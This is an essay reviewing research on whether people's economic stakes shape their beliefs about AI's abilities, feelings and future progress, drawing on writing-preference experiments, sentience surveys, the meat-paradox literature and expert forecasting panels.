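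In the largest comparison for fiction, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers trained at leading American creative writing programmes wrote short passages in the style of famous authors. AI models did the same, some with only instructions and examples and others after being fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works. 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

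| Readers | Chose AI for quality, instructions and examples only | Chose AI for quality, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The first column of figures is derived from the published odds ratios. In a similar comparison that counted majority votes, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced the gap between experts and laypeople from 38.7 points to 6.7.

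The trained writers' dislike of the first set of AI passages may reflect expertise. They agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, which suggests they shared a standard, and clichés explained part of their dislike. They may also have had different tastes from the general readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly laypeople, cared most about rich language and accessibility, which helps explain why experts and laypeople disagree about AI stories.

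But the trained writers may also have rejected some passages because they suspected AI had written them, since experts can often recognise AI writing without a label. They were less likely to choose a passage that detection software could easily identify as AI. The software flagged 97 percent of the passages from models without fine-tuning and 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have changed the writers' preferences by improving the prose, or by making it harder to tell which passages came from their competitor. The writers had also produced the human passages, though none judged their own.

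The same problem arises in medicine. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three expert evaluators compared medication advice from ChatGPT and physicians. The labels were hidden, but the evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT, so any bias against AI could still have affected their ratings.

Mental health clinicians did no better than chance at a similar task, telling an expert's answers from GPT-4's. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, showed 43 licensed clinicians in Sweden pairs of answers to letters from a newspaper's advice column, one by an expert and one by GPT-4. The clinicians rated the AI's answers at least as highly as the expert's on scientific quality and higher on some kinds of empathy. But about 94 percent of the time, they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. They gave answers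 an average of 4.1 out of 5 for sharing the reader's feelings when they thought an expert had written them, and 2.4 when they thought AI had.

Those clinicians may have marked down anything that looked like AI to defend their profession. They may equally have assumed that the better answer must be human, like the people who chose a favourite picture in the online art test. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 participants could rarely tell ChatGPT's answers about couple therapy from therapists' answers, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher. Both the clinicians and this larger group therefore thought well of AI advice when they didn't know its source, though they judged different texts.

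In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as coming from AI, alone or with a human. The differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the label didn't make the advice seem harder to understand. There is little comparable evidence on doctors. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found no overall difference between physicians' ratings of AI answers when they knew the source and when they didn't. But only five physicians took part, and they rated answers to different questions in the two stages.

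Programmers provide better evidence, because AI can do much of their work and researchers have tested them in larger numbers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft software engineers review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. Randomly assigned labels indicated whether the code's author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of its author's competence. The seniority label did affect these ratings, so the engineers responded to at least some labels. However, the AI label was part of a short message beside the code, and the researchers didn't check how many engineers noticed it.

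Ninety-eight percent of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, where an experiment by Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated code authors who used AI as 9 percent less competent. The penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Reviewers who had adopted it had the same occupation, so having a job that AI can do was not enough to make people penalise its use.

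Engineers who already disliked AI may have chosen not to use it. If so, using it didn't cause the difference. Microsoft's engineers may also have a financial reason to think well of AI coding tools, because the company sells them.

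## Does economic threat affect who thinks AI understands or feels?

Many people think that some jobs require feelings as well as skill. If a good therapist must be able to feel, a machine without feelings can't replace one, so therapists who fear for their income have a reason to hope that AI feels nothing.

### Who thinks AI can feel?

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues compared AI researchers with the public. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 people who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They asked about subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a first-person point of view. This is slightly broader than sentience, because it would include a machine that saw colours but never enjoyed or disliked anything.

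| Median estimate of the chance that | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| it will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| it will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| it never will | 10% | 25% |

Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's answers into a single forecast and found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts, although the difference in the last row was significant. People within each group also disagreed widely. The researchers' mean estimate for 2024 was 12 percent and their median was 1 percent, so a minority must have given high figures.

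AI researchers have a stake in AI's success, but no simple motive fits their answers. They saw slightly less experience in current AI than the public did, though a wish to make AI seem impressive might have led them to see more. They also thought it less likely than the public did that AI will never feel anything, though a wish to avoid awkward questions about how companies treat AI might have led them to say it never will. Their technical knowledge could explain both answers, and so could functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of.

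The public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AIMS survey, which questioned 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought some AI was already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked the public by what year the chance of sentient AI would reach 50 percent, and the median answer was 2050.

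People can also seem far more sceptical than either survey suggests. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma, who looked and behaved exactly like a human. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts all agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70 percent credited an ant with more feeling than Emma. Giving her a lifelike robot body or an exact digital copy of a human brain raised her ratings only slightly.

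Many participants said they doubted Emma's feelings because she wasn't biological. Caviola also suggests that people may find such an AI hard to imagine, or may believe that feelings require a soul. None of these reasons concerns income. An AI colleague could compete for one's job, but every version of Emma was a colleague, so the study can't show whether the possibility of competition affected participants' answers.

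Experts are much more open than the public to the idea that AI could be conscious. In a podcast interview (PRISM's *Transcript*), Caviola estimates that about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. In a survey of 67 experts that Caviola ran with Brad Saad, the median expert put the chance that it is possible at 90 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability. Caviola also acknowledges that people who already thought conscious AI was likely may have been more inclined to study it.

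Economic motives could easily influence opinions this unsettled. But a difference between two groups of workers could also come from their religion, their philosophy or the wording of a question.

### From doubting feelings to doubting ability

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks AI could perform at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task for which most AI researchers thought so.

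This premise links two beliefs that could otherwise vary independently. If a task requires subjective experience, AI can do the task only if it has such experience, which sets an upper limit:

- chance that AI can do the task ≤ chance that AI has subjective experience

The public's median answers put the chance that AI has subjective experience at 5 percent in 2024 and 30 percent by 2034. Someone who gave those answers and thinks therapists need subjective experience can't consistently give AI a higher chance of being able to work as a human-level therapist by those dates. They can reach this conclusion without knowing how AI performs in therapy. An AI researcher who doesn't think therapists need subjective experience could give AI a 1 percent chance of having it and still be nearly certain that AI can do the job.

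The premise also works in the other direction. Suppose the same person becomes convinced that an AI is as good as a human therapist. They must then conclude that it has subjective experience, give up the premise, or decide that what the AI does isn't really therapy. A therapist who fears for their income would probably find the last option most attractive, because they could accept every test result and still believe they are irreplaceable. That would be motivated reasoning, but it would be hard to detect, because the therapist wouldn't be wrong about how well the AI performs.

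There is some evidence against the premise, at least for short written advice. In the couple therapy experiment described earlier, participants could rarely tell ChatGPT's answers from therapists', and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher. A therapist could fairly reply that therapy involves much more than writing one good answer, and that clients want someone who cares about them. The second point is about what clients want, so it would hold even if an AI did everything else equally well. If clients will pay extra for a therapist who can feel, human therapists benefit when clients believe that AI can't, whether or not feelings make anyone better at the work.

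Dreksler and colleagues compared AI researchers with the public as a whole, so their results don't show whether therapists, judges and authors hold the premise more often than other people do. If authors held it much more strongly about writing than about therapy, and therapists did the reverse, that would suggest motivated reasoning. The same pattern could also appear if people appreciate the role of feelings only in work they know well.

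People may make a similar argument about understanding. A literary translator might say that software can't translate an elegy well because it doesn't understand grief, and that it can't understand grief because it has never felt any. Someone else might say that software understands a contract well without feeling anything about it. So whether people think AI understands may depend on whether they think it feels in some work, and on what they think it can do in other work. To find out whether economic threat affects these beliefs, a survey would have to ask people in several professions about understanding, feeling and ability separately, and about other people's work as well as their own.

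### Do people who feel threatened see less of a mind in AI?

Psychologists have tested whether people who feel threatened by AI think it has less of a mind. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) analysed an online survey of 283 Americans about robots and AI, both as they were in 2021 and as they might become. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with six statements about threat. Three measured realistic threat, for example that robots were causing more job loss for humans. The other three measured identity threat, for example that robot technology was challenging the essence of being human.

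They also rated the minds of future AIs from 0 to 100 on six items, three about cognition, such as thinking analytically, and three about emotion, such as having feelings. Pauketat and Anthis expected people who felt more threatened to show AI less moral consideration, which in their study included rating its mental capacities lower.

| One point more (on a seven-point scale) of | Difference in the mind credited to future AI (0 to 100) |
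|---|---|
| Prejudice against AI for not being biological | −4.9 |
| Belief that the boundary between life and technology is vague | +4.6 |
| Identification as a science fiction fan | +4.3 |
| Identity threat | +2.6, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Realistic threat | −1.7, not significant |

These figures adjust for demographics and several other traits. Being a science fiction fan predicted people's views of AI minds much better than feeling a realistic threat did. Neither kind of threat significantly predicted whether people thought fairness considerations applied to AI.

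But the result for realistic threat is too imprecise to rule out defensive denial. The confidence interval runs from −3.9 to +0.5 for each point of threat. The estimated rating is about 10 points lower at the top of the threat scale than at the bottom, but the difference could plausibly range from 23 points lower to 3 points higher. A 23-point difference would be large, given that the average rating was 55.

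The analysis may also have hidden part of the effect, because it compared people with the same level of prejudice against non-biological minds. Fear of losing their job might lead a worker to believe that artificial beings always count for less than humans, and therefore to credit them with less of a mind. By holding that prejudice constant, the analysis would exclude this effect of the threat.

Combining cognition and emotion in one score can also hide differences between people. A frightened translator who considers AI highly rational but completely unfeeling might give higher ratings than a calmer colleague on the three cognition items and lower ratings on the three emotion items, yet have the same average. Pauketat and Anthis found that the cognition and emotion items formed separate groups, so a future study could analyse them separately.

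The sample is also poorly suited to questions about economic threat, since only 4 percent of participants worked with a robot or AI. The job item concerned humans in general, so a person who agrees that robots are destroying jobs may be in no danger of losing their own.

### Does seeing a mind in AI make it more threatening?

There is better evidence that beliefs about AI's mind can affect how threatening it seems. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people see a mind in it and show moral concern for AI, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. The effect of sentience on perceived threat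 was inconsistent.

These results fit the distinction between agency and experience. An AI that acts on its own could take over someone's work, while one that only has feelings might even attract sympathy. However, the participants rated the threat from AI in general, which includes far more than job loss. They also don't seem to have fully separated agency from experience, because describing an AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous too.

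Pauketat and colleagues randomised what people read about AI's mind and then measured how threatened they felt. They did not test the reverse effect, in which a threat to someone's job changes what they believe about AI's mind, but their experiment makes surveys harder to interpret. If seeing a mind in AI makes people feel threatened, and feeling threatened leads them to deny that AI has a mind, the two effects could cancel out. That might be why realistic threat predicted so little in the earlier survey.

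The AIMS surveys have the same difficulty. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to see more of a mind in AI, became more concerned about its welfare and felt more threatened by it. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could have caused all three changes. The rise in perceived threat didn't stop people on average from seeing more of a mind in AI, but the people who felt newly threatened may not have been the same people who saw more of a mind.

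Identity threat is also hard to interpret. Believing that future AI will have emotions may make people feel that humans are becoming less special. The three identity items also agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.50, where 1 is perfect), so they may not have measured a single attitude. The "AI Effect" suggests that people can keep seeing humans as distinctive by changing what they value in humans, without changing their opinion of the machine.

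### What meat-eaters believe about animals

People who profit from AI have a different motive. If AI could suffer, using it might be wrong, or at least more expensive. There is little direct evidence about this motive, so researchers look to a similar problem that psychologists have studied for longer, the "meat paradox". Most people dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway, and one way to reduce the conflict is to believe that the animals don't suffer much.

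*An economic model of the meat paradox* (Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich, 2020) reviews evidence that meat-eaters tend to attribute less capacity for suffering to farm animals than vegetarians do. That could be because people who already believed animals suffer gave up meat, so experiments are more informative. In one, Bratanova and colleagues described an unfamiliar animal, a tree kangaroo, and told some participants that people commonly ate it. Those participants rated it less capable of suffering than the others did. But they might reasonably have assumed that people tend to eat simpler animals, in which case being told that people ate it would be evidence about the animal's mind.

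An experiment by Bastian and colleagues avoids this objection. They randomly assigned people to eat either roast beef or apple and, before they ate, asked them to rate the mental capacities of cows. Those about to eat beef gave lower ratings. The assigned food gave people no evidence about the minds of cows, so this result is hard to explain without a motive. The effect may not be very robust, however. In a similar experiment by Loughnan and colleagues, people offered beef jerky showed less moral concern for animals than people offered nuts, but the two groups' beliefs about the minds of cows did not differ significantly.

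Memory may help people hold on to convenient beliefs. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?*, ran nine experiments with 3,162 people. Some participants read statements about an animal, half suggesting that it had a mind (such as that it can use tools) and half suggesting that it didn't (such as that it can't recognise itself in a mirror). Soon afterwards, meat-eaters remembered more of the statements suggesting a mind when the animal was a dog, but not when it was a pig. Vegetarians and vegans remembered more of those statements for both kinds of animal.

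The researchers knew exactly what people had read, so they could identify mistakes without settling how clever pigs are. But after a week, vegetarians' memories also showed signs of shifting towards the evidence against pigs having minds. Vegetarians have no meat-eating to justify, so something other than that motive must affect memory too. The participants were also not randomly assigned to be vegetarians.

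The motive doesn't seem to affect everyone equally. In two studies with 355 and 251 participants, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (*Meating of the Minds*) reminded people of the link between meat and suffering. People who were more committed to eating meat responded by denying animal minds more strongly, as did people who were less open to ideas or less able to manage their emotions.

### How a price could change a belief

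Hestermann and colleagues turn the meat paradox into a model with a surprising prediction, that expensive meat makes people more realistic about animal suffering. In the model, a consumer who eats a quantity *c* of meat gets:

- satisfaction = U(*c*) − *p* × *c* − ω × *x* × *c*

U(*c*) is the pleasure of eating the meat and *p* is its price. *x* is how much harm the consumer *believes* each unit does to animals, and ω is how guilty that harm makes them feel. Actual harm doesn't appear in the formula because only perceived harm causes guilt. The consumer can therefore feel better by eating less meat or by believing the harm is smaller, though ignoring bad news takes some mental effort.

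This example uses made-up numbers. Let U(*c*) = 10*c* − *c*²/2 and ω = 1, so the best quantity to eat is 10 − *p* − *x*. The consumer learns that the harm is 4 but could, with effort, keep believing it is 1.

| Price | Accepts the news (*x* = 4) | Denies the news (*x* = 1) | Gain from denial, before effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | eats 4, satisfaction 8 | eats 7, satisfaction 24.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | eats 1, satisfaction 0.5 | eats 4, satisfaction 8 | 7.5 |

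If the effort of denial lowers satisfaction by 10 units, denial is worthwhile when the price of meat is 2 but not when it is 5. At the higher price the consumer would eat little meat anyway, so there is less guilt to avoid. A price rise from 2 to 5 therefore changes what this person believes about animals, although the price contains no information about them. It also cuts their consumption from 7 to 1, compared with a drop from 4 to 1 for someone who had accepted the news all along.

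In the same model, making people feel guiltier can backfire. Consumers who can easily eat less meat do so, and then have less reason to deceive themselves. But those determined to keep eating it have more guilt to escape, and so a stronger reason for denial.

A related prediction is that when a good substitute for meat appears, people should expect to eat less meat and so have less reason to deny the harm. An experiment testing this had mixed results. Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, randomly assigned 6,000 US adults to read about conventional meatballs, plant-based ones, or ones grown from animal cells without slaughter. Reading about the cell-grown product made people less concerned about animal farming, contrary to the prediction. But some of those readers also saw comments calling the product disgusting and unnatural, and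 people led to view it more favourably were more concerned about farming, as predicted.

Freitas-Groff and colleagues suggest that people reacted against an innovation that seemed to threaten a familiar option. This is a reason not to rely too much on the model, because people respond to new technology for reasons other than avoiding guilt. The experiment also measured moral concern about farming, which can change even if people's beliefs about animals' minds do not.

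### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The comparison fits best where people sort animals and machines by use. Pauketat and Anthis cite a 2018 study by Wang and Krumhuber in which people credited robots built for companionship with more emotional capacity than robots built for profit. This resembles the effect of calling a tree kangaroo food. But Wang and Krumhuber varied the robot's purpose, not what participants stood to gain from it. People might also reasonably expect engineers to give a companion robot more emotional capacity than a warehouse robot.

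In a 2025 paper, Caviola, Jeff Sebo and the philosopher Jonathan Birch compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to animals. According to the newsletter *Weekly Psych Update*, they expect an AI's role to affect how people treat it, as an animal's role does. People feel more for dogs than for pigs, although both are highly intelligent, and they may likewise treat AI better as a companion than as a commodity. People may also favour biological minds over silicon ones and feel threatened by an AI that is too capable.

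The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence. *Uncharted waters* describes what Birch and Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem. Animals usually have no reason to imitate humans, so a pig's squeal is good evidence of pain. But developers often design AI to produce humanlike output, so a chatbot's statement that it is in pain is much weaker evidence. Someone who profits from a chatbot and dismisses its complaints may just be reasoning well, while most meat-eaters would find it much harder to defend the view that pigs feel nothing.

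The motives are also more mixed than they are for meat. Caviola lists economic reasons to resist the idea that AI is sentient. Protecting AI could raise prices and slow innovation, and paying it for its work would shift wealth away from people and the companies they own. Workers might also worry more about jobs that depend on emotional connection, such as caregiving. But some of these consequences would give people a reason to want AI to be sentient.

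| Who | A reason to deny that AI feels | A reason to believe that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who compete with AI | Jobs that seem to need feelings stay human | Rights or wages for AI would make it a more expensive competitor |
| Companies that sell AI | No need to pay for protecting it | Customers may value a companion that seems to have feelings |
| People who use AI | They can use cheap services without guilt | Their bond with a companion seems more real |

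Economic threat therefore doesn't clearly favour either belief. A translator might deny that AI feels to defend the idea that translation needs a human, but might also support the idea that AI feels in the hope that lawmakers would restrict its use. A firm that translates with AI is closer to the meat-eater. If the price model applied to the firm, cheaper AI would lead it to use more AI, which would give it more reason to believe that AI feels nothing.

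Companies' incentives also differ in practice. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) asserts that AI companies have strong incentives to train their models to deny being conscious, whether or not they are. Caviola likewise suggests that companies might adjust their definitions of sentience to avoid scrutiny. But Dreksler and colleagues point out that Anthropic has begun to assess possible welfare concerns about its AI, while the head of AI at Microsoft has called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous. Both companies sell AI, so a shared interest in profit can't by itself explain their different positions.

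### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied people's economic stake in AI and then measured whether they think it can feel, though one may exist because the subject is new and spread across several disciplines. Caviola describes what seems to be the nearest equivalent, a 2025 study by Carter Allen and Caviola. Participants played a game with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as if it were sentient. They could earn more money by "harming" the AI, which then described its pain at length and begged them to stop.

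On average, people harmed the AI in about 1.8 of three rounds. They rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. If they had been trying to justify taking the money, we might have expected the rating to fall. But the AI's pleas could have raised it at the same time, and Caviola doesn't describe any version in which people earned more or less for harming the AI. Many of those who held back said harming the AI was simply wrong or a sign of bad character, so some people gave up money without believing it could suffer much.

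The low starting point is a problem for any such experiment, because an average rating of 9.5 can fall by only 9.5 points, however strong the motive for denial. Denial would be easier to detect if researchers asked about a future AI. In Pauketat and Anthis's 2021 survey, people gave the minds of future AI an average rating of 55, which leaves much more room for a drop.

The memory experiments on animals suggest another way to measure bias. Researchers could show people balanced evidence about whether an AI system has feelings, promise a random half of them a share of the profits from selling its services, and later test what everyone remembers. If that half remembered less of the evidence for feelings, the promised profit would be the likely cause. Researchers could draw this conclusion without settling whether the system feels anything.

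To test the effect of economic threat, researchers could give translators the same evidence about a system that competes with them, but vary what would happen if it were found sentient. They would tell half the translators that their professional association would campaign to restrict the system's use, and the other half that sentient systems would be allowed to join the association and compete for its best-paid work. If translators believe whatever suits their income, the first group should find the system more sentient than the second group does.

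## Do experts' careers and interests bend their forecasts?

People who build AI usually expect more from it than other people do, and they tend to earn more if everyone else comes to agree with them. This financial interest could explain their forecasts, but so could better information, since insiders use the newest models and watch them improve. Self-selection could also explain them, because someone who thinks AI is a fad is unlikely to apply for a job at an AI company.

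If insiders have better information, their forecasts should turn out more accurate, and outsiders who see the same evidence should move towards them. If selection is the cause, recruits should hold the same views on their first day as they do five years later. If interest is the cause, people's forecasts should shift when their stake does, for example when they receive shares or leave the company, and their errors should tend to favour their own financial interests.

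It isn't always obvious which forecasting errors would benefit an expert. Investors like to hear that a company's software will soon do most office work, but the same forecast may alarm regulators. An academic who built a career on a rival approach has a reason to hope that today's models disappoint.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The most direct comparison comes from an interested party, Anthropic, which surveyed US adults and its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the staff who responded. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

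*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the methods. The public sample was 10,980 people from an online panel, and 1,334 staff from all departments answered an internal poll. Both groups judged when AI could do various tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it for them. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. This difference can't explain the gap between the groups, because even if 21 percent of the public had answered "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them expected the discovery, the public's figure would rise only to 52 percent.

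Selection could explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, but it would have to be strong. The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are 0.64 to 1 among the public and about 10 to 1 among the staff, or about 16 times as high. If nobody's views changed after joining, people who expected the discovery must have been about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who didn't. That is conceivable, since few sceptics would want to work there. The staff must also differ from the public in education and occupation, so the gap would probably be smaller if they were compared with similar people at other companies.

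There is also good reason to think the staff have seen things that most people haven't. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. An agent's hour isn't worth an employee's hour, and even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The study also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. But if better information fully explained why insiders and outsiders forecast differently, we might expect them to disagree about the present as well. Insiders may instead have a better sense of the trend, because they remember how little the tools could do a year earlier.

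Sacher and colleagues found that staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about as strong as it was among the public. This counts against the simplest version of the interest account, in which employees believe whatever makes their company look good, because such employees would presumably combine high hopes for AI with little worry about jobs. The staff seem to share the public's view of how the labour market works but expect AI to advance much faster.

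When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4 percent among the public and 17.1 percent among staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. The groups did disagree about how much time AI saves now. Among staff, 59 percent said a task took them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work.

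Such reports are unreliable even when the person has nothing to sell. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the extra value they produced had medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. In an earlier METR experiment, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Those developers weren't selling AI, so Anthropic's staff could be exaggerating their time savings without a commercial motive.

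The METR survey offers a hint that self-interest affected people's answers. People at startups reported larger gains than others, and METR's own employees reported the smallest of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. But heavy users also reported larger gains, and METR suspects that its own staff gave low figures because they knew about the earlier experiment. In that case, information would explain their caution, though they may also have given an old finding too much weight.

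Experts who argue in public also mostly agree about the present and disagree about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opposing sides rarely differed over current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the state of the technology but not about how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone argues as they do. Still, motives have more room to influence a forecast than a claim about current facts, because listeners can't yet check the forecast.

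### Forecasters without a career in AI

A better comparison group for experts would be people who forecast well and have no particular stake in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, includes such people in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). These "superforecasters" qualified through accurate forecasts, mostly of world politics. Most earned the title in a research tournament that ended over a decade ago, and others earned it on a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

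In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when "artificial general intelligence" would arrive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Most of the panel would also have to agree that this had happened.

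The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, *if it did*, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80 percent chance and, on the same condition, expected it in 2047. Both dates become later after accounting for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. The experts' overall probability reaches 50 percent when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, since 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. Their conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so it reaches 62.5 percent around 2057.

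These dates are compatible with the forecasts from Anthropic's staff because the milestones are so different. One Nobel-level discovery in one field could come long before a system that beats good professionals at everything from contract law to marketing. A person could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050, so comparing these two surveys doesn't show how much insiders and outsiders disagree.

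Within the panel, though, everyone answered the same questions, and the people with careers in AI were not the most bullish.

| Question (April–May 2026) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year by which AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

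The superforecasters expected faster AI progress and better results than the experts did. If having a stake in AI caused such expectations, the opposite should have been true. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, calls the difference between the public's worries and AI insiders' optimism "night and day". Superforecasters don't work in AI for a living, but they are optimistic too, so working in AI can't be the only source of insiders' optimism.

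But only 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) worked in industry. The others were 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. An average across the whole group could easily hide a bias among those paid by AI companies. In the panel's first results, the Forecasting Research Institute found that industry leaders were far more optimistic about the pace of change than either the experts or the public. Their financial interest could explain this, but so could selection, since people who expect slow progress are less likely to found an AI company.

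Superforecasters aren't neutral about everything, either. In a survey published in February 2026, FRI asked them when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, the firm that manages the pool of superforecasters, objected to how FRI presented the answers. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) maintains that "bullish" is the wrong word, and that the best answer is superforecasters working with AI. The firm may be right, but it has a financial interest in this question because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

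Experts have also been more cautious than outsiders about AI. *Expert and Nonexpert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) reports Toby Walsh's early 2017 survey of experts in AI and robotics and readers of an article about AI. The experts thought fewer occupations were at risk and expected human-level AI decades later than the readers did. The readers chose to take part, so they can't be taken to represent the public. But people in AI had careers to promote in 2017 too, so a wish to talk up the field would not explain why they were more cautious than the readers. The evidence may have changed since then, or the field may have attracted a different kind of person. Far more money is also at stake now.

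### Did AI researchers exempt their own job?

AI might take AI researchers' own jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Their median forecasts were that AI would translate about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, drive lorries by 2027, do the work of a shop assistant by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. Of the four occupations that all respondents were asked about, they expected AI to take over their own last, decades after surgery.

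This looks like the own-other gap found among ordinary workers, but some of it comes from the survey's wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 45 years. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the median was 122 years, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The question about AI researchers was part of the second version. Thinking about whole occupations seems to have made every distant date later, so even a researcher with no wish to be irreplaceable would have given a late date for AI research.

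Researchers also had respectable reasons to predict that AI research would be automated late. Much of the work is choosing which questions to ask, and no system in 2016 could do anything like that. Like people in other professions, researchers knew the hidden difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs, such as surgery.

The respondents' forecast for the rest of the economy is harder to defend. They expected full automation to come decades after machines could do AI research, but those machines could presumably speed up the automation of everything else, so full automation ought to follow fairly quickly. The gap looks more like a failure to think through what the first forecast implied than like self-protection, since a researcher who wanted to feel needed would have had no reason to add those decades.

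A proper test for self-exemption is to ask both surgeons and AI researchers when AI will be able to do each of the two jobs. If each group gave a later date for its own job than the other group did, the cause would be either knowledge that outsiders lack or a motive. If surgeons also expected AI research to be automated after surgery, the researchers were probably reporting a common view of which work is hard.

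Insiders have since changed their minds. More than half of the Anthropic staff who responded to a survey expect AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030, while few other American workers expect this of their own work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now treats the automation of software engineering as one of the first big milestones. According to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, early this year moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

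AI staff presumably still want to feel needed, as they did in 2016, so the change in their forecasts looks like a response to evidence. They may also find the prospect of being replaced easier to accept than a translator would. If they own shares in their company, they could become rich when AI replaces them, so losing their jobs would hardly be an economic threat.

### Do people put advanced AI within their own lifetimes?

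Some forecasters may want to live to see advanced AI, or hope that it will keep them alive. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death through technology tended to expect the breakthrough when they would be about 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned her observation into the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive as late as it can while they are still alive.

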